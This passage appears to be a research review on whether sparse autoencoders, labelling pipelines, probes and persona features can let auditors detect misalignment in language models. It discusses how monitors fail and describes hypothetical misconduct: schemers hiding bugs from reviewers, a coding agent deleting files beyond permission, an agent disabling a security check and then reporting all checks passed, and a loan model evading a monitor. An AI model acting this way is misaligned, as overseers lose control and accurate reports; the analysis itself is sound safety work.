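Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations built in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

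They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions fixed at random. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

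One test measured how well people could edit facts with the SAE. The researchers trained a mask that selects which latents to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score and the share of variance explained in the table come from two different SAE designs.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
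|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with directions near a random start also came close to the fully trained SAE on descriptions, with an average accuracy of 0.88 against 0.90. This is limited evidence against trained SAEs, because the constraint leaves training considerable freedom. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training is free to choose. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can still give a latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, far more than chance would.

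The versions with fully random parts are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse on both measures. They still did well, which surprises me less than the near-ties do.

In an SAE whose decoder directions were fixed at random, the single best latent for a concept such as sentiment or programming language identified it with 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A fully trained SAE of the same design did no better. Random directions can't be the model's own units, so identifying a concept with this accuracy doesn't show that a latent is one of those units. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. An auditor who searches two million latents for one that tracks deception should therefore compare the best one found with the best latent from an SAE of the same size with random decoder directions.

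Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a rejection of SAEs. If a dictionary clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features.

### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Bal directly tested whether the toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions used the features found. For each feature, Bal found the latent with the most similar decoder direction, checked whether that latent was active when the feature was present, and measured the effects of ablation and steering.

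In an SAE with four active latents at a time, all 22 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Two of the matches were above 0.999, but the matched latents were inactive on all 500 samples that contained the feature, and ablating them had no effect. Bal calls such matches causally inert. In a worse SAE, with 13 active latents at a time, 3 of the 18 recovered features had inert matches.

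The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the worse SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 closest matches were inert, but most of those 17 were too dissimilar to count as recovered. Results also vary a lot between runs. The worse SAE recovered 11% of the features on average in earlier experiments, but 18 of 22 in the later one.

The two inert matches in the better SAE arose because the toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, f and −f, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. The latent's activity is ReLU(f · h), which is 1 when h = f and 0 when h = −f. Bal's matching rule ignores sign, so it counts the latent as a match for both features. A rule that accounted for sign would have reported the second feature, −f, as missing.

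Steering with these latents still worked. Pushing one of them in the negative direction raised the matching feature's output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. A direction can therefore work very well for steering even if its latent is useless for monitoring. Bal recommends testing each latent for its intended use, and repeating the test after every retraining of the SAE.

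There is much less evidence from a real model. Of the seven concepts with a reasonably close match in a published GPT-2 dictionary, one had an inert latent. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of inert latents runs from under 1% to 58%. The typical ablation was also not very specific. It affected words related to the concept only 1.6 times as much as words related to the other concepts, compared with 134 times in the better toy SAE.

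### Proving that an explanation is right

All these tests use samples of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The strictest way to show that an explanation supports such predictions is to use it to prove something about the network's behaviour.

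Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to test explanations of how a model works. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers turn an explanation into a program called a verifier, which takes the model's weights and calculates a provable lower bound on the model's accuracy on a given distribution of inputs. A good explanation gives a high bound from a short calculation.

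Gross and colleagues used small one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list. Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists proves its exact accuracy. A researcher who believes that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output can write a shorter proof. Roughly speaking, they check whether the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, and whether the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. The proof must also allow for the attention that smaller numbers still receive. It is thousands of times shorter, but the minimum accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true accuracy.

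The height of the bound helps measure faithfulness. The verifier has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so the bound drops if the model relies heavily on something the researcher missed. The verifier works with the model's actual weights and doesn't intervene on its activations, so a good bound can't come from an edit that works through the wrong mechanism.

The main obstacle with larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation approximates the model's weights with something simpler, and the errors in that approximation may have no pattern that can be described briefly. Suppose 1,000 errors each shift a result up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 0.3, but a bound based only on the errors' sizes has to allow for 10. Later steps can multiply this uncertainty until the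 bound is worthless, even though the model works well. SAE reconstruction errors would probably cause this problem too, especially the part that larger dictionaries don't seem to reduce.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates that assume the leftovers behave typically. This might improve accuracy, but it gives up much of what an auditor wants from a proof, because a planted backdoor could be in the leftovers and would not behave typically. Auditors would also need a formal definition of the behaviour they want to rule out. Such a definition is easy to write for a task like outputting the largest number, but nobody has one for deception that a verifier could check.

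### What a certificate for an SAE covers

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal offer a more practical guarantee that works on models of up to eight billion parameters. They replace one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions and use the results to bound how badly the original model predicts text. In simplified notation, the bound is

L(original) ≤ L(SAE) + g + Δη

L is the average loss in bits per token, where lower is better. L(SAE) is the loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only latents seen in an earlier calibration sample. The gap g is the average difference reconstruction makes to the loss. η is the share of new inputs that need a latent outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The full version adds an allowance for the limited number of test samples.

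For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the bound before that allowance is

6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029 ≈ 7.17 bits

The original model's measured loss is about 5.3 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary. Certificates for layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 can meet this standard with enough test data, but no amount of test data is enough for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16. GPT-2's results varied much less from layer to layer, so the pattern may be specific to Llama and its SAEs.

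This is a very low standard for an auditor. Layer 20 meets it, even though replacing its activations changes the model's top prediction 64% of the time. The bound also applies to average loss on 32-token passages of English web text. Average loss, like explained variance, may barely change when a direction that matters on very few tokens is missing.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say the certificate doesn't cover what individual latents mean or whether they play a causal role. In one experiment, they reassigned each latent's activity to another latent chosen at random, and the loss gap grew substantially. This shows that the identities of the latents matter for reconstruction, but they point out that the same could happen with a dictionary nobody could interpret.

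### How hard it is to find a circuit

Better methods may also run into computational limits. Korznikov and colleagues cite classical results that learning a sparse dictionary is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Bal notes that even finding the code with the fewest active entries is NP-hard, which is why SAEs use approximations.

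Finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is NP-hard too, even in a very simple network. Suppose each hidden unit has activity 1 on some of the test inputs and 0 on the rest, and s is the sum of these activities. The network outputs

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

which is 1 if any unit is active and 0 otherwise. A researcher wants the smallest set of units that keeps the output at 1 on every test input when all the other units are set to zero. This is the same as choosing the fewest sets that together cover every item in a list, a standard NP-hard problem called set cover. For 200 units, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible circuits to choose from.

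Hardness results like this concern the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to analyze. In practice, researchers rank units by their estimated influence and keep the top ones, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. This can produce a circuit that works, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

An auditor can expose a fault by finding one working circuit, but showing that a model is safe may require proving that no circuit of a certain size produces some harmful behaviour. In the simple network above, anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it on the test inputs. But when no such circuit exists, computer scientists don't expect that there will always be a short proof of this.

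## Naming the features and picking out the worrying ones

Even a complete and faithful dictionary is only a list of numbered directions, so auditors still have to work out what each latent responds to and which latents could indicate misalignment. They use language models for most of this work.

### How automated labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each latent was active. For each latent, they showed another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. A language model then used this description to predict the latent's activity on other passages.

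The prediction test has several versions. In "simulation", the scoring model estimates the latent's activity on every token. In "detection", it only predicts whether a passage activates the latent, which is much cheaper. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, labelling 2.1 million latents would cost about $420 and scoring the labels by detection about $12,000, while the most expensive form of simulation would cost about $4.6 million.

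The scores are consistent, but it is less clear what they measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard labelling benchmark five times on one dictionary and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin couldn't check the benchmark against known features, because the synthetic features available for this have no meaning in natural language. Heap and colleagues found that untrained networks can get similar scores.

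Another difficulty is that language models both write the labels and grade them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this a self-referential loop. Their tool compares labels from several models, scores them in several ways and has a person judge a selection of latents. They acknowledge that the models may agree only because of a shared bias.

### What strong activity says about weak activity

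Labellers often see only the passages that activate a latent most strongly, which can mislead them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. They found that a neuron could seem to have an obvious meaning in one collection of text and a different one in another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one neuron got three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections.

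Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. The sentences that most activate a direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction is random, so a clear pattern among them is weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

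SAE latents have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five passages, four of which activated a latent to a similar degree, and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the passages with the strongest activity, compared with 20% for random guessing.

In a variant for language models, all five passages activated the latent, but one at a different strength. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If each latent represented a single property that was either present or absent, the weak passages would look much like the strong ones, and accuracy would be near the 20% expected by chance. A latent that responds to fraud when strongly active might therefore respond to something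 vaguer, such as any talk of money, when weakly active.

Paulo and colleagues found that showing the labeller passages from the whole range of a feature's activity produced labels that predicted weaker activity better but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were more specific. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses five of the strongest passages and five random ones as a compromise, because the strongest were often so alike that the labeller described only their wording.

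Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to be too short for latents that track something over a longer text. A latent that tracks a plan through hours of work could easily be one of these.

### How often the labels are wrong

A stricter test is to write new text from a label and check whether that text activates the latent. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had a language model write ten sentences for each label and counted those that activated the latent to more than half its recorded maximum. They tested 300 latents in each of six layers. GPT-4o-mini had written the default labels, which came from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents.

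| Model and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels | Labels from He and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

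Some of the failed sentences may have activated the latent weakly, so these figures may overstate how many labels are simply wrong. But some labels were badly wrong, such as GPT-5's description of one latent as responding to verbs ending in "-s", when it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The model trained by He and colleagues did best in every layer, probably because its training favored labels that produced real activity.

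Many labels are too broad rather than wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" still scored well. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a perfect judge using this label would be right 99.5% of the time. But out of a million ordinary passages, the label would fit about 10,100, and the latent would be active on only 100 of them.

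Broad labels are especially dangerous when an auditor is looking for reassurance. If a latent labelled "dishonesty" responds only to tax fraud, its inactivity is almost no evidence that the model is being honest.

The problem may get worse as dictionaries grow. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) scored from 0 to 1 how well a latent's activity distinguishes text written to fit its label from random text. The Neuronpedia labels scored 0.43 for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and 0.29 for one of about 65,000. But Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries got better scores. Both results make sense if larger dictionaries have narrower latents, because a slightly broad label is often good enough for recognising text that activates a latent, but not for writing it.

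Several latents can also share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled latents and found only 235 different labels. About 82% shared a label with at least one other latent, and 101 were called "plural nouns". The sample probably exaggerates the problem, since many latents came from the same conceptual area and the labels covered two models and many layers.

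Sharing a label is harmless if an auditor wants to monitor every latent called "deception", but it's a problem if one of them responds to villains in novels and another to the model misleading its user, because only the second should raise an alarm. McCann points out that detection scores can't reveal this difference, since the same label can accurately predict when each latent activates, and suggests testing each label on passages that activate one latent but not its closest neighbours. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise count a label as well supported only if it holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

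A latent with a good label can still be inactive when it should be active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies SAEs that keep only the k largest entries of the code. Rewording a passage without changing its meaning can push a latent below the cutoff, which sets it to zero. This happens mostly to rare latents, which are often the ones an auditor cares about most.

### Filtering millions of latents

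The safety case that Grosse sketched at Anthropic filters latents for human review by their labels and by whether they activate when the developers tell or steer the model to misbehave.

Filtering out a relevant latent is a worse error than keeping an irrelevant one. Suppose 50 of 2.1 million latents are relevant, and the filters keep 80% of these and 0.1% of the rest. The auditors then receive 40 relevant latents and about 2,100 irrelevant ones. They can discard the irrelevant ones by reading them, but they will never look at the ten relevant latents that the filters removed.

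DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) show in *The Secret Agenda* how searching by label can fail. They put 38 models in a game where lying about a secret role was the best way to win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, most latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, though one labelled as secrecy was reliably active. Steering more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop it from lying, although steering a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

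DeLeeuw and colleagues call these results preliminary, and several explanations are possible. The labels may be wrong, other latents may have absorbed this kind of lie, or the model may represent bluffing in a game differently from other deception. In a second experiment, on insider trading, the latents that best distinguished responses that made the trade from refusals had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data". An auditor searching for deception would not have picked them. But these latents may only reflect the trade orders in the responses that made the trade.

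The second filter avoids this dependence on labels, but it tests a different kind of misbehaviour. A model that lies because its developers told it to is following instructions, so the active latents may represent playing a villain, while a latent for deceiving the developers on the model's own initiative stays inactive.

### Features that are almost never active

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how developers could find the features that Grosse's alarms depend on. A feature such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan works as an alarm only if it is almost never active in normal use. But SAEs and labellers both need examples of a feature being active, and these are scarcest for the features that would make the best alarms.

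Ordinary latents show a mild form of this problem. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens, so the labeller had no examples to label them from. With text closer to the model's training data, the share fell to 1%. Choosing better text can help a lot, but developers have no collection of text in which their model sincerely plans a catastrophe.

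Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways to get examples:

- Learn the features on the model before safety training, or on a version trained only to act as an agent, and hope that they still work afterwards.
- Record the model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not produce itself.
- Prompt the model to behave badly. This probably isn't enough for the worst features, because developers don't want a model that would cause a catastrophe when told to. It might work if a separate safeguard normally blocks such prompts and the developers switch it off for the experiment.
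- Perturb the activations until the model misbehaves. It is unclear how to learn a dictionary on a steered model and then apply it to the unsteered one.

Moderately worrying features are easier to find. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. Developers could identify a feature that is active during the role-play and check whether it is also active when the model assures them that code with a backdoor is safe.

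All of these methods rely on features keeping their meaning when the model misbehaves on its own. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. They would need realistic model organisms. A model with poisoned training data seems feasible to make, but a realistic schemer is much harder. Developers could also wait for the first real schemer and study that, which he called a risky game.

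Grosse replied that finding these features is an open problem and may not be possible. Individual features might not be specific enough, in which case developers could use circuits or combinations of features. For example, an alarm might go off only when a feature for harmful intent is active and a feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is inactive.

This would partly answer the objection, because both features could be common and only the combination would have to be rare. A dictionary could then learn harmful intent from thrillers. False alarms would also fall sharply. Suppose a model handles a million sessions a day, and the intent feature is active in one innocent session in 10,000, always because of fiction. That gives 100 false alarms a day. If the fiction feature is also active in 99.9% of those sessions, the combined rule gives one false alarm every ten days. Even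 at that rate, the model would soon reach the handful of activations after which the developers in the sketch withdraw it.

The exception for fiction also means that a real plan presented as a story might not set off the alarm. Developers would again need examples of real plans to find out how often that happens.

### Who labels the features

Grosse's sketch has a weaker, trusted model label the latents. If the subtlest features need a stronger labeller, that labeller would itself need auditing, using labels from yet another model. Grosse called this an infinite regress and suggested that weaker models might still automate part of the work.

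How serious this is depends on how much better strong models are at labelling. In Puri and colleagues' tests, scores rose from 0.39 with a very small labeller to 0.58 with GPT-4o mini, but only to 0.61 with the larger GPT-4o. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were about as good as a person. But in He and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did much better than GPT-4o mini. None of these experiments tested features that only a strong model could recognise.

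An untrustworthy labeller would struggle to pass off a plainly false label, because anyone can run the target model on new text and check whether the label predicts when the latent is active. The greater danger is a label that is true but leaves out the important part, such as "software testing" for a latent that is active only on faked test results. McCann's test could expose this omission by comparing faked results with honest ones, provided someone thought to include both. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

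Neel Nanda doubts that human researchers will make interpretability highly reliable, but he says he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers as capable as people might achieve. They could, for instance, inspect every latent in detail, though he expects other uses of them to be a higher priority for safety. If each latent took an hour, 10,000 copies of such an AI working around the clock would inspect 2.1 million latents in about nine days, and a million copies would inspect a billion in about six weeks.

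With that much labour, auditors would no longer need to filter latents by rough labels. The AI researchers could also write text to activate latents that ordinary text rarely activates. In a small example from He et al.'s model, a sentence written from a latent's label activated that latent to 136, above the previous recorded high of 81. But AI researchers this capable would be the models that Grosse worried about trusting. They couldn't fake a latent's activity on a given text, but they could stop looking once they had found a harmless explanation.

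## Whether misalignment would show up as a feature

Suppose auditors had a complete dictionary, the model computed with the dictionary's latents, and every label was correct. The auditors would then know what the model was representing at every token. To conclude that the model is aligned, they would also have to tell good aims from bad ones from those representations, which may not be possible.

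### Writing about a plan and having one

In the safety case that Grosse sketched at Anthropic, a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan sets off the strongest alarm. Grosse expects this feature to be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. To write the character well, a model has to represent his intentions, which may be hard to distinguish from considering a harmful plan of its own.

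Language models seem to use the same features for characters and for themselves. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the assistant a user talks to is one of many characters the model learned to simulate from its training text. Their evidence includes a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts", which was active when Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reveal something it knew and also on stories about characters who conceal their feelings.

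Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found something similar for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and averaged the activations to get a direction for each emotion. These directions track the emotion relevant at the current token and don't persistently track the feelings of any one character, including the assistant. They also influence how often the model resorts to blackmail or reward hacking. An auditor who sees "desperate" active during a task therefore can't dismiss it, even though the label doesn't show whose desperation it is.

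A feature can also be active without having its expected effect. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined why a Claude Haiku model refuses a maths question when told to play a preschooler. A feature for "cannot easily be solved" contributes to the refusal. But the feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student and doesn't refuse, so it doesn't cause a refusal alone.

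*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in linear probes for deception. Earlier work had found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. To train the standard probe, researchers give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and the probe learns to tell the two apart. The deceptive examples are themselves a kind of role-play, so it isn't surprising that the probe responds to role-play.

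Natarajan and colleagues scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, but scored only 0.374 on one where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though such probes may partly learn quirks of the dataset. The activations apparently contain a lot of information about deception, but no single direction they tested captures all of it.

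Part of the difficulty is that an intention to deceive depends on what a model would do in other circumstances. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is being strategically deceptive.

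A complete dictionary would help, since it could show whether the model was representing the listener's beliefs. But the auditor would still need to change those beliefs and see whether the model's answer changed.

### A novelist and a schemer

An auditor could see the same features for harmful plans, concealment and code review active in two models. One model might be writing a thriller about an AI that hides a bug from its reviewers, while the other is actually hiding a bug from its own reviewers.

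If these were two copies of the same model, their activations would have to differ somewhere. The activations at one layer, over all the tokens so far, determine everything the later layers compute, so identical activations would give identical output. A complete dictionary would have to show the difference, perhaps in a latent for fiction or one that represents whose plan it is. The auditor would only have to recognise which latent mattered.

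Two models could have the same features active and still behave differently, because their features could be connected differently. In the novelist, the plan feature might affect only the words of the story, while in the schemer it affects the code the model submits. A list of active features can't show this difference.

In practice, an auditor would read the transcript to see whether someone had asked for a thriller. Anthropic used context this way in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, discarding flagged transcripts that had an innocent explanation. This works well for ordinary fiction, but a scheming model could try to make the text the auditor relies on look innocent.

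### Harm from innocent parts

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, and the monitor didn't catch this.

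An auditor would probably see a "nationality" latent active while the model read an application and a "critical tone" latent active while it wrote the summary, both of which are normal in this job. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model learned a reflex rather than a plan to conceal anything. If they are right, even a perfect dictionary may have no feature for secret discrimination.

The auditor could test for the bias by changing only the nationality in an application and checking whether the "critical tone" latent became more active. But the auditor could learn much the same thing without a dictionary by comparing the two summaries. The dictionary would be more useful if it showed that nationality influences tone before anyone had thought to test for it.

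### Mistaken values without deceit

A model may also have bad values and make no attempt to hide them. Suppose a coding agent decides whether to delete some files without asking. It represents how much the deletion would help with the task and how likely it is to exceed the agent's permission, then computes

score = help − w × risk

and deletes the files if the score is positive. The weight w is how much the agent cares about its permissions.

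| Agent | "Helps with the task" | "May exceed permission" | Weight w | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Asks first |
| Careless | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Deletes the files |

The auditor would see the two considerations represented equally strongly in both agents. A latent for deleting files might become active in the careless agent afterwards, but the auditor would learn little more from it than from the deletion itself. The difference in values is in w, a connection between features. A real model is unlikely to make decisions this neatly, but the same problem arises whenever two models consider the same things and weigh them differently.

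Behavioural tests should be good at catching such faults, because the model isn't trying to pass them. Smith and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, which may reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. Developers can measure sycophancy in the model's answers and change the training. But they will notice mistaken values only in the kinds of situation they test, and an audit that monitors for deception won't cover the rest.

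### A fault spread over a long task

Some faults may not be present at any single moment. For example, an agent might work on a codebase for several days, starting each session by reading its notes. In the first session it switches off a slow security check and writes "check off during testing". In a later session it shortens this to "check off". In the next, it takes the note to be project policy and assures a reviewer that the code has passed every required check.

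An auditor would see latents for reading notes, following conventions and reporting results. No session contains a harmful plan, and the last one doesn't contain a lie, since the agent reports what its notes imply. Someone has to compare the notes and actions across sessions to find the fault. If the agent had planned the harm at the start, features for the plan might have been active while it wrote the first note, but not necessarily in the sessions where the damage occurred.

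Marks and colleagues describe another way a system could pursue a goal that none of its personas has. If developers trained a model to maximise engagement, it might learn to switch between personas until it found one that held the user's attention. The auditor would see a series of ordinary personas, none of which was trying to keep the user talking.

Other gradual faults may be easier to see. Marks and colleagues cite research that found a direction in activation space associated with being an AI assistant. In some conversations, such as emotional ones, models drifted away from the assistant's usual position along this direction and behaved less like assistants. An auditor who tracked a model's position along this direction throughout a conversation could notice the drift.

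### The evidence from persona latents

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that misalignment can show up in features. They found a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o that could be used to increase or reduce emergent misalignment. They also measured how much this latent's average activation rose after fine-tuning on good or bad advice in various domains, and the rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

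The latent also responded before the bad behaviour became visible. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples. The latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment had appeared by 25% bad examples for health advice and by 75% for code.

The same latent gave some warning of a different fault in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. This model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active in it than in a version trained not to cheat. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it couldn't access and to remove safety checks.

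The toxic persona latent has a version of the Voldemort problem, since the training passages that activate it most are usually quotes from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues could still use it because they compared models on the same 44 prompts, so if a model became more villainous after fine-tuning, the prompts couldn't be the reason. An auditor with only one model and an unusual transcript can't make this comparison.

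*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* largely replicated the result in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of their answers misaligned, compared with under 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. The researchers then steered the models trained on good advice with about 30 features per model, chosen mainly by their labels. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for "harmful jailbreak persona" made 62% of answers misaligned.

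They also steered with features picked at random from the 200 whose activity had shifted most. In the three models compared, these random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for features chosen by label, so the labels were informative. But only a fifth of the features chosen by label induced misalignment, most of the 200 had no apparent connection to alignment, and the size of a feature's shift didn't predict its effect.

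Misalignment may also show up as a drop in a feature's activity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The largest fall was in an "assistant persona" latent, which is normally active at the start of every assistant message. Restoring its activity by steering brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. An auditor who looked only for bad features becoming active would overlook this loss.

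Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked latents by their estimated influence on bad answers. The same latent ranked first for emergent misalignment and for undue validation of users' beliefs. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. But GPT-5 described the passages that activated it most strongly as political argument and emotionally charged commentary, so an auditor searching the labels for deceit or malice could easily have missed it.

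### How far the persona result generalises

Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect similar results for other faults. If the assistant is a character that the model assembles from people and machines in its training text, its dangerous traits should be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The model should represent these traits with features it already uses for other characters, and those features should also be active when it plays a character with those traits. Rare features would then be a much less serious problem, because human writing is full of ambitious and resentful people.

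They are unsure how complete the persona explanation is. Features that a model reuses from its original training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns later, so researchers may be finding mostly the reused ones. Longer training on agentic tasks could also teach models to pursue goals in ways that don't resemble any character. The explanation may be incomplete even for emergent misalignment, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on insecure code respond quite differently from the original models playing toxic characters.

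Wang and colleagues call their experiment a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what fault to look for, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the misaligned persona was likely to be among the largest changes. They took one step towards finding unknown faults by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100 out of 2.1 million.

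The result therefore supports using features to detect when training has pushed a model towards a familiar bad character. It gives much less reason to expect that features would reveal a patient schemer. Steering with the toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o talk like a comically evil villain, whereas a competent schemer would mostly talk like a helpful assistant. The loan model and the agent with the misleading notes might never resemble a villain.

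### From features to circuits

If the same feature can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, an auditor could look at how it connects to other features. Elhage and colleagues suggested this in their 2022 footnote, and Grosse likewise notes that whether a feature is worrying may depend on the circuits it takes part in. In principle, circuits would distinguish the novelist from the schemer and show that the coding agent gives little weight to its permissions.

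Researchers can already trace some of the connections that matter for a particular prompt, as in the example of Dallas and Austin. But to show that a deception feature never takes part in some computation, an auditor has to read the model's connections for all prompts at once. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, explains why this is hard even if the features are correct.

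The pentagon network from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows the problem. The effective connections between its five features are the entries of the matrix

U = WᵀW

The network is meant to copy each feature to itself, which takes five connections, but all 25 entries of U are nonzero. The other 20, which are 0.31 or −0.81 for vectors of length one, are nonzero only because the features' directions overlap. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

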